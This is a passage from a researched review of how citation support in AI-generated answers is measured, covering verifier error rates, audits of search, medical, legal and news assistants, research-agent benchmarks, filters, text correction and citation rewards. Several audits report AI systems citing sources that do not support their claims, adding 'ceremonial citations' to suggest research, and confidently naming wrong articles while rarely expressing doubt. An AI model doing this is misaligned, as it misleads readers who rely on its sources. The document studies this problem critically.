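An evaluator needs human labels for roughly 900 supported citations to estimate a sensitivity of about 0.90 to within two points with 95% confidence. If the true unsupported share is 4%, labelling 900 random citations would measure it to within about 1.3 points, while the corrected estimate could still be off by four points. In this case, the evaluator would do better to ignore the verifier and report the human result. Lee and colleagues work out which combinations of error rates and true scores make the verifier worth using, and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from the labelled sample.

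A medical example from Edwards and colleagues has the same problem. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test.

The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, mainly because the estimate of the test's specificity comes from only 32 people.

Godbole and Jia tried the correction on generated text from six systems. They measured MiniCheck's error rates on one system's output, used them to correct the rates for the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. They also tried moving the threshold until the flagged share for the measured system was as close as possible to the human figure. The table gives the average distance from the human figures, in percentage points.

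| Type of text | Uncorrected | Corrected by formula | Threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse for three of the four types, while moving the threshold improved them for all four. The formula did worst when the error rates came from the system with the fewest unsupported claims, because that system had too few such claims to measure specificity. In that case, the average error for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries was 65.6 points.

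Borrowed error rates can also reverse a comparison between two systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the model Mistral Large marked two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so no single pair of error rates suited both. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but with an interval from −64 to +53 points. The study used exam answers rather than citations, but a citation verifier would cause the same problem if it judged one system's writing style less accurately than the other's.

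### Support and correct conclusions

Goo and colleagues also checked that AttrScore measures support rather than truth. They ran it on 843 items from PubMedQA, a dataset whose labels record whether a study's conclusion is yes or no. If a trial asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure and finds that it doesn't, the label is "no", but the trial fully supports the claim that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure.

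AttrScore's verdicts had almost no relation to the labels (kappa 0.02), which Goo and colleagues call the intended result. A verifier that couldn't understand medical text would also have scored about 0, so the control is informative only alongside SciFact, where AttrScore's kappa was 0.38 on the 802 additional pairs.

### What a published score must state

Readers can compare two attribution scores only if each comes with the following information.

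- The verifier, including its version and prompt. On the same 802 SciFact pairs, AttrScore had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.48 with one prompt, and 0.87 and 0.72 with another. If 5% of citations were unsupported, these prompts would give measured rates of about 8% and 16%.
- The threshold for accepting a claim, and how the evaluator chose it. Goo and colleagues, for example, set theirs to catch a chosen share of unsupported citations.
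- The unit that the score counts, such as facts, sentences or whole answers. In one model's summaries of interviews, people found that 19% of the sentences were unsupported, but 49% of the summaries had at least one such sentence, according to Godbole and Jia's figures. Any correction also needs error rates for the same unit, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out.
- The source text that the verifier read, and whether software shortened or divided it. When Godbole and Jia cut documents into pieces of about 500 tokens, the share of supported claims that MiniCheck wrongly rejected rose from 16% to 36% on a dataset of claims from Wikipedia.
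- The results of human validation on similar text, with sensitivity, specificity and the number of labels behind each. Fiedler also recommends confidence intervals and, for comparisons, separate figures for each system. People should label a sample of accepted citations as well as flagged ones, because the flagged ones can't reveal what the verifier missed.

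## Auditing deployed systems

Audits of commercial products rarely report all of this information, and they measure different things. Some test whether a citation supports its claim, while others test whether a link opens or whether a tool can name the article a quotation came from. Companies also update their products every few months, so most published rates are for versions that are no longer current.

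### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers. The questions ranged from real Google searches to essay topics from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers collected the answers in February and March 2023. They had 34 screened crowdworkers judge them, usually with one person per answer. Three people judged each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed at least 82% of the time.

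On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (citation precision). Results differed greatly between the products.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
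| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat cited so little that it lowered the average recall by more than 13 points. Without it, the other three average 65%.

Raters tended to find engines with more precise citations less useful, and the correlation between precision and perceived usefulness across the four products was −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from sources explains this. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which makes its statements easy to support with citations but can leave the question unanswered. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution instead.

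The explanation is plausible, but the correlation rests on four data points, and the usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 on a five-point scale. The correlation is also between products, so it doesn't show that the more useful answers from any one product had worse citations, although that is roughly the conclusion in the paper's introduction.

Recall also depended on the type of question. It averaged 58.5% for Google searches with an answer in Wikipedia, 47.8% for questions from other sources, and 44.3% for the Oxford essay topics. When a search finds no page that answers the question, the engine apparently writes an answer anyway, with no source to cite.

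### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) audited medical answers with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. The pipeline pairs each statement in an answer with the sources given for it, and GPT-4 judges whether the sources support the statement. The 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, covered five models, 1,200 machine-written questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of the judgements compared.

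Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. Web search helped, but nearly half of the answers from GPT-4o with search were still not fully supported. These rates count whole answers, so an answer fails if even one statement is unsupported. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) repeats the range as a share of citations rather than answers, which would be a much worse result.

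Counting whole answers also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of supported statements and its errors were independent, it would fail about 40% of fully supported ten-statement answers. An agreement rate of 88% on single statements is consistent with errors of this size, so the rates for whole answers are less certain than those for statements. The models in the preprint all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

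### Legal research tools and misgrounded answers

Vendors of legal research tools had advertised them as free of invented citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools between March and May 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or selected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. People with legal expertise scored every answer by hand. Another person independently scored 48 of the answers, and agreement with the first scores had a kappa of 0.77.

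The study calls an answer "misgrounded" if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply. For example, the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is misgrounded because that case is about police questioning. An answer that cites nothing for its key claims is "ungrounded". The study treats it as incomplete because it doesn't falsely imply that a source supports it.

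In this study, a hallucination is an answer that is either incorrect or misgrounded. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Ask Practical Law AI on slightly more, and Westlaw on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Excluding incomplete answers, hallucinations made up nearly half of its answers, compared with about 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a mistake.

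None of these figures is an attribution score, because the researchers scored grounding only for correct answers. A false statement with an irrelevant citation counts as incorrect, and the bad citation goes unrecorded. A false statement can also have a source that supports it. When asked about the standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a real case that describes it. A rater applying the "according to this source" criterion might well accept the citation, as with the 1950 textbook on chromosomes, but a lawyer who relied on it would be wrong about the law.

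In other errors, the cited source did not support the claim, but software would find this hard to catch. An answer from Westlaw stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The court's opinion contains very similar words, but they describe what the defendant had announced. An answer from Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision that struck it down.

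Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations after it writes the text and withholds any that its database flags as overruled. If so, the filter improves citation precision but leaves the claims most likely to be false without citations, which makes them the hardest to check.

LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers point out that the claim is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, so the 17% figure applies to the first version.

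### Finding an article and answering a question about the news

In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from news articles, using ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review published the results that March in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

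The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times out of 200 but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. Grok 3 gave 200 citations, and 154 of them led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the right article.

In this test, the tools had to recognise a passage. They had no claims to support, although headlines often make the test sound like a measure of unsupported claims. Some publishers had blocked the crawlers that collect web pages for the tools. The researchers didn't expect every answer to be right, but they did expect the tools to admit when they couldn't find the article. The standard for links was also stricter than support requires. Several tools linked to a copy of an article on Yahoo News instead of the publisher's page. A reader can check a claim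 just as well against the copy, though the publisher loses a visitor.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, did ask about support. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 of the answers, partly on the question "Are the claims in the response supported by the source the assistant provides?"

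The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Despite the wording of the question, this category includes answers that give no sources or describe them wrongly, and these problems mostly affected Gemini. In one answer, Gemini cited a satirical Radio France broadcast as its source but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Therefore, neither Gemini's 72% nor the overall 31% is a rate of unsupported citations.

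In some of the other examples, the cited sources simply don't support the answer. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, but many of the figures were in neither of its sources. Perplexity's answer to a question about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included two quotations that appear in none of the cited BBC articles. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research.

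Two features of the design may have affected the rates. Every question included a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led the assistant to cite that broadcaster for claims it had found elsewhere. The raters also worked for the broadcasters whose material they were checking. This helped them notice misquotations, but the broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

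The BBC had run a smaller study six months earlier. Among answers rated by the BBC alone, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The first study used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison probably doesn't exaggerate the improvement. The EBU has expressed interest in continuing the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round appears to have come out. In the second study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both assistants have since moved to newer models.

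### Extracting citations from a report's markup

The answers in these audits were short enough for people to read, but a deep research agent can write a report with dozens of citations, so an auditor who wants to compare many agents needs software to find each claim and its source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built such a system at the accounting firm PwC and used it on 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*.

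Models usually write reports in Markdown, a simple markup in which symbols in the text stand for headings, bold type, links and footnotes. The software converts this into a syntax tree, a nested outline of the document's parts, in four stages:

1. It standardises line endings and spaces.
2. It removes blocks of computer code, which can contain bracketed numbers that look like citations.
3. It builds the tree and collects every citation in it, including numbered references, footnotes, links and bare web addresses. A range such as "1–3" becomes three citations.
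4. It lists each address once, however often the report cites it.

It then splits the text into sentences and assigns the citations to sentences. No language model is involved, so the same report always gives the same sentence-citation pairs. *DeepResearch Bench* uses a language model to extract the statements, so a second run could give a different list.

The rule for assigning citations to sentences strongly affects the score. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software also applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation. Suppose a report contains these three sentences, with one link after the last: "Lindmere council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021. It set the fine at £200. Noise complaints fell by a third the next year." The linked page covers only the complaints, but the software applies the link to all three sentences.

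Onweller and colleagues' rule produces three pairs, of which one passes, so the score is 33%. Liu and colleagues assign a citation only to the sentence that contains it, so citation precision is 100% and citation recall is 33%. Both methods count two sentences as unsupported, the first because the citation doesn't support them and the second because they have no citation. Onweller and colleagues' rule suits models that use one citation per paragraph to cover the whole paragraph. It is harsh on models that use the citation to cover only the last sentence, and software can't tell which use is intended.

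The paper also does not describe a step that removes sentences without a checkable claim. A remark such as "These changes deserve a closer look" could therefore inherit a citation and fail the attribution check.

### A working link, a relevant page and a supported claim

The software downloads each cited page and applies three checks to every pair, each with a yes-or-no result.

- Link Works asks whether the page opens. Missing pages, timeouts and blocked access all count as failures, so this check can't separate an invented address from a page that keeps out automated visitors.
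- Relevant Content asks whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence. A language model decides after reading at most the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words.
- Fact Check asks whether the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers, dates and assertions. A language model answers no if the page contradicts them, lacks them or leaves the matter uncertain.

Although Onweller and colleagues call the result of the last check "factual accuracy", it measures support, since the judge sees only the cited page.

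The 14 models received questions from *DeepResearch Bench* and BrowseComp, whose questions take persistent searching to answer. In the table, "Reports" is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Reports | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
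| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
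| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to a relevant page, but only 47.7% of its pairs passed the Fact Check. In at least 46% of its pairs, therefore, the page is on the right topic but doesn't support the sentence, according to the judge. A reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages wouldn't notice the problem.

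Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on its predecessor.

It is less clear how far to trust the absolute figures. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the Fact Check after manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't name the judge or report its sensitivity and specificity. Rates depend heavily on the judge, so a different one could raise or lower all of them. The researchers also don't say whether the Fact Check, like the relevance check, used only the first 5,000 characters of a page. If it did, truncation could account for some of the failures.

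The sample also seems smaller than the 130 questions the paper mentions. A success rate of 83.3% is 25 out of 30, but no whole number out of 130 gives that percentage, and every rate in the column is possible with 30 questions. If so, Pixtral Large's scores would come from five reports.

Onweller and colleagues infer a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy, because OpenAI's models cited the most and Anthropic's had the best scores. The companies differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence. A better test would vary how much a single model searches.

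### More searching, less support

In a second experiment, the researchers limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls. A tool call is a single action such as running a search or opening a page. The table gives the share of pairs that passed the Fact Check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
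| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant. The paper's summary gives the average drop in factual support as about 42%. This is the mean of a 62-percentage-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude, so it describes neither model well. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls.

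The scores at two calls may be unreliable. The paper doesn't report how many pairs each percentage is based on, but these scores could come from as few as 14 pairs for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude. If Claude's 80% is four out of five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%, and most of its decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's final score must come from at least 120 pairs, so its fall from 46% at 10 calls to 17% at 150 is harder to attribute to chance, although pairs from the same report often share a fault and so aren't independent.

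The main benchmark raises another doubt. Frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls on it, but the paper doesn't specify whether this is per question. If it is, GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% is well above the 17% to 37% it scored in the second experiment with limits of 70 or more tool calls.

### What could explain the drop

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. A model that has read 100 pages has more chances to mix them up, and may cite one page for a figure that came from another. The stable relevance scores fit this explanation, since the wrong page would usually still be on topic. Something similar could happen if the agent condenses its notes to make room for new pages, as with the summaries that Hirsch and colleagues checked.

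But the relevance scores would also stay high if the models cited as carefully as before and the test became harder to pass, which could happen in several ways.

A model that makes only two tool calls has little material and may write a few general sentences that closely follow one page. With more material, it can include exact figures, dates and comparisons. A sentence with four details fails if the cited page lacks any of them, so more specific reports would score lower even with the same error rate per detail.

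More searching also lets a model combine sources. The software checks each sentence against one page at a time, so a sentence that needs two pages, like the claim about the coup in Kinshasa, fails against both. People want research agents to synthesise, and the more a report does so, the more often this will happen.

Longer reports may also have more sentences per citation, so the rule that extends a citation backwards would attach it to sentences it was not meant to cover. Deeper searches may also lead to longer documents. If the Fact Check reads only the first 5,000 characters of each document, it would be more likely to miss the evidence in them.

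Eswaran and colleagues describe a further difficulty with agents that analyse cryptocurrencies. A single question can require 10 to 20 tool calls, and the results often conflict because prices and other figures change within hours. They therefore distinguish whether a source supports a claim from whether it was the right source to rely on. An agent that finds three values for the same quantity might report the latest one but link to a page with an older one. The agent would have made a citation error by choosing the wrong source rather than by misremembering one.

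Researchers could test most of these explanations on the existing reports. They could check each failed sentence against every page the agent had opened. If another page supports the sentence, the model cited the wrong page, and if none does, the model probably misread a page or added something from memory. Judging each sentence against all its cited pages together would show how much of the decline comes from sentences that combine sources. Counting the details in each sentence would show whether the reports became more specific. Without these tests, the experiment shows that deeper searches lowered this score, most clearly for GPT-5.4, but not that they made the model worse at using its sources.

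### Comparing the audits

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The main audits can be grouped by similar questions.

| Audit | Question asked | Sample | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Do the cited pages support the sentence? | 1,450 questions to each of 4 search engines | Crowdworkers | 51.5% of sentences fully supported |
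| Wu and colleagues, 2024–25 | Do the sources support every statement in the answer? | 1,200 medical questions in the preprint | GPT-4, compared with doctors | 50–90% of answers not fully supported |
| Magesh and colleagues, 2024 | Is the answer correct, and does its source support it and apply? | 202 legal questions to each of 3 specialist tools | Legal experts | 17–33% of answers wrong or misgrounded |
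| Columbia Journalism Review, 2025 | Can the tool identify an article and link to it? | 200 excerpts to each of 8 search tools | Researchers | Over 60% of answers incorrect |
| EBU, 2025 | Does the answer have sources, and do they support it? | 2,709 answers from 4 assistants | Journalists | 31% with significant sourcing problems |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | Does the link open, is the page relevant, and does it support the sentence? | Research reports from 14 models | A language model | 24–77% of pairs supported |

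The 2023 and 2026 results don't show whether citations got worse, because the audits set different tasks and scored them differently. In 2023, citation precision averaged 74.5% for engines that wrote short answers and often copied their sources. In 2026, only one of the 14 models passed more than 70% of its Fact Checks, but these agents wrote long reports on harder questions. The 2026 audit also extended citations backwards over whole passages and used a different kind of judge. Measuring change over time would require putting the same questions to successive products and judging the answers in the same way, as the BBC roughly did.

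The figures from 2023 to 2025 all describe products that their makers have since updated or replaced. Onweller and colleagues' study has the most recent figures of the six, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since.

Some audits from later in 2026 test for falsehoods or examine the choice of sources, not whether the sources support the text. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It tested whether chatbots reject false narratives spread by foreign states, which they could do without citing anything. Popular chatbots mostly rejected the narratives and did better than ordinary search engines. AI summaries at the top of search results did less well but still rejected them most of the time.

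In September, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders reported that chatbots were presenting content from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). Attribution scores don't measure source quality, so they wouldn't reveal this problem.

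## Filtering, correcting and training with attribution scores

Audits score answers that readers have already seen. Developers can instead run a verifier before showing an answer, and withhold or correct weakly supported claims. They can also use the verifier's verdicts to train a model to write better-supported answers. In all these uses, the verifier's mistakes affect what readers see as well as the score.

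### What a filter costs

When a citation scores below the threshold, software can flag the claim, delete it, or decline to answer the question. Flagging removes no text, but it helps only if someone reviews the flagged claims. Goo and colleagues chose flagging for their system, which marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review.

Deleting the claims a verifier rejects also removes supported claims that it rejects by mistake. The table shows what would remain of 100 claims, 80 of them supported, if the three verifiers made errors at the rates that Goo and colleagues measured on SciFact.

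| Verifier used as filter | Supported claims kept, of 80 | Unsupported claims kept, of 20 | Share of remaining claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| AttrScore | 72 | 9 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 2 | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 20 | 1 | 97% |

Replacing GPT-4o with DeBERTa-NLI would delete 17 more supported claims to remove one more unsupported claim, and the score would still go up. Verifiers seem to reject fewer good citations in real answers than in SciFact, so filtering would probably delete fewer supported claims in practice.

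A filter can also delete correct claims when the verifier makes no mistakes, because a correct answer may not cite every document needed to support it. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions for which they knew the answer and all the documents needed to support it. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 cited it almost every time it answered correctly. When the answer required a chain of two to four facts from different documents, GPT-5.2's correct answers cited 87% of the necessary documents on average, and Llama 3.3 70B's cited 49%. A filter that deleted every answer with incomplete citations would therefore mostly remove answers that combine sources, which are the hardest for readers to work out on their own.

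Declining to answer has a similar drawback. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that supports its answers with quotations. When it declined the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its score in human evaluation rose to 90% on factual questions and 80% on questions that need an explanation. If these scores are the shares of attempted questions that received good answers, only about 60% of all the factual questions and 53% of all the others received one. Some of the declined questions would probably have received good answers too, so the 90% and 80% should always appear with the share of questions declined.

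### A guaranteed catch rate

Goo and colleagues call their system a guard. As described earlier, it flags every citation that scores no higher than the *k*th-lowest of *n* known unsupported citations. If the guard may miss a share α of unsupported citations, then

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 25 examples and α = 0.1, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 23.4, so *k* is 24 and the second-highest of the 25 scores becomes the threshold.

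The guarantee assumes that a new unsupported citation is exchangeable with the 25 examples, meaning every ordering of the 26 scores is equally likely. The new score is at or below the threshold in 24 of its 26 possible ranks, so the guard catches it with probability 24/26, or about 92%. A tie with the threshold counts as a catch, so ties can only raise this probability.

A developer might instead just take the 90th percentile of the 25 scores. When Goo and colleagues tried this on 1,000 random samples, it caught 84.8% of unsupported citations on average, compared with 92.2% for the guard's rule. With 200 examples, the two rules performed almost equally well.

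Small samples have other problems. With 25 examples and a target of 98%, the formula gives position 26 in a list of 25, so the guard would have to flag everything. That target needs at least 49 examples. The guarantee also holds only on average across the samples a developer might have drawn. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, there is a 27% chance of drawing a sample whose threshold catches fewer than 90% of future unsupported citations. With 200 examples, the catch rate will usually be within about four points of the target.

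A larger sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong kind of error. The threshold that caught 90% of easy errors, where the passage lacked the answer, caught only 37% of SciFact's contradicted claims. A threshold set to catch 98% of the easy errors still caught only 61% of the contradicted claims. Real errors are probably a mixture, so the true catch rate would fall between the figures for the two kinds. Setting the threshold on harder errors would also mean more review, since it would flag about 46% of citations, whereas the threshold for easy errors flagged about 3% of OpenScholar's and 6% of PaperQA2's.

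Goo and colleagues advise developers to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and set a new threshold from the unsupported ones. But flagged citations all have low scores, so the sample leaves out every unsupported citation that the verifier passed, and the new threshold can't be higher than the old one. A random sample of all citations would avoid this, but if 5% were unsupported, a developer would have to label about 4,000 to find 200 unsupported ones.

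### Correcting the text

A small edit is often enough to make a claim agree with a source. RARR, which Gao and colleagues built on Google's PaLM model in 2022, looks for evidence after a model has written a text and then edits the text to match what it finds.

1. PaLM writes questions about everything in the text that needs checking.
2. For each question, RARR runs a web search, takes five pages and keeps the most relevant snippet.
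3. PaLM compares the answer that the text gives to the question with the answer in the snippet. If they agree, the text stays as it is.
4. If they disagree, PaLM picks out the words at fault and rewrites them. In the example about nostrils, "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". The software rejects very large edits.
5. After going through all the snippets, RARR attaches up to five of them as evidence.

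Searching with questions works better than searching for the sentences being checked, which tends to find pages that repeat the claim. One text stated that California produces the most peaches in the United States. A search for that sentence found an article that made the same claim. A search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

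An editor could reach perfect attribution by replacing the whole text with a page from the web. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure preservation:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance / length of the original, 0)

Intent is 1 if people judge that the revision completely keeps the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the revision. If intent is 1, changing 10 characters in a 100-character text gives a preservation score of 0.9. The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation.

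The table gives results for PaLM's answers to factual questions. People rated the attribution. EFEC is an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, ran its own searches, so its starting score differs.

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
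| RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

EFEC looks best on attribution alone, but it often shortened a passage to one sentence or dropped the later sentences. One passage named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission and said that the commission began in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC kept only the commission's start year, which is fully attributable but leaves out most of the information. RARR kept the other details and corrected the reporting year from 2016 to 2015.

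RARR leaves too much unchanged, including most claims for which it finds no evidence. Gao and colleagues did much better by hand, editing 30 passages until they judged every one fully attributable, with preservation still at 88%. RARR can also break an argument by changing one fact. It correctly changed the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand.

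### Moving the citation

If a claim is fine and only its citation is wrong, the citation can be changed without editing the text. Before Goo and colleagues' guard flags a citation, it ranks the other retrieved passages by the words they share with the claim, using BM25, a standard search formula. The verifier then checks the top passage, and the guard moves the citation only if that passage passes. In one case, a model wrote that certain attacks are used to identify leaks of sensitive information, but cited a passage that only described training word embeddings on sensitive data. The guard moved the citation to a passage on how machine learning models leak information.

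On 1,375 questions about research papers, BM25's top-ranked passage was the one people had marked as supporting evidence 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the verifier's own scores and 3% for a random choice. Two Gemma 4 models reached 74% and 76%. The stronger model did no better than BM25 on the half of the questions where answer and passage shared the most words, but on the quarter with the least overlap it was right 53% of the time, compared with 30% for BM25.

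Each of these questions had a supporting passage. However, Goo and colleagues report that most of the claims their guard correctly flagged in real answers had no support in any retrieved passage, so citing a different passage could not fix them.

Buchmann and Gurevych try to prevent incomplete citations by combining the model's own citations with a search method's ranking and the model's attention values, which indicate how heavily it weighted each part of its input while writing. The combination achieved an average relative improvement of at least 5% over the model's own citations across their datasets.

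### Training models to support their answers

GopherCite was an early attempt to train a model to support its answers with evidence. Menick and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human preferences, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The survey *Transformer models* (2023) describes this step as teaching the model whether an answer was supported as well as whether it was plausible.

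*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to assess whether retrieved passages support its text as it writes. A separate model first added special markers to the training texts, including one for whether a passage supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all. The main model learned to produce these markers along with the text. When it answers a question, it drafts a continuation from each of several passages, and the software uses the markers' probabilities to choose between the drafts. Answering therefore requires no separate verifier, but the model has to detect its own errors.

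Later systems turn support into a numerical reward. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a deep research agent with 8 billion parameters. A language model acts as judge and gives each claim two marks. The mark for recall, *r*, is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support from all the cited snippets together. The mark for precision, *p*, is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they are not. A claim without a citation gets a *p* of 1, and its *r* is 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. The claim's score is

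*f* = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*)

or 0 if both marks are 0, and the reward for the answer is

0.6 × (average of *f*) + 0.4 × (share of citations that lead to a real snippet)

An answer in which nothing has support therefore still earns 0.4 if its citations exist.

Most of the training signal came from a list of criteria for each question. A language model wrote the list based on search results, then added new criteria during training by comparing the agent's answers. On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised the agent's citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6.

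To test the effect of the citation reward, Shao and colleagues split a training run at step 650 and continued one branch with the reward and one without it, both to step 1,300.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA (scientific questions) | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

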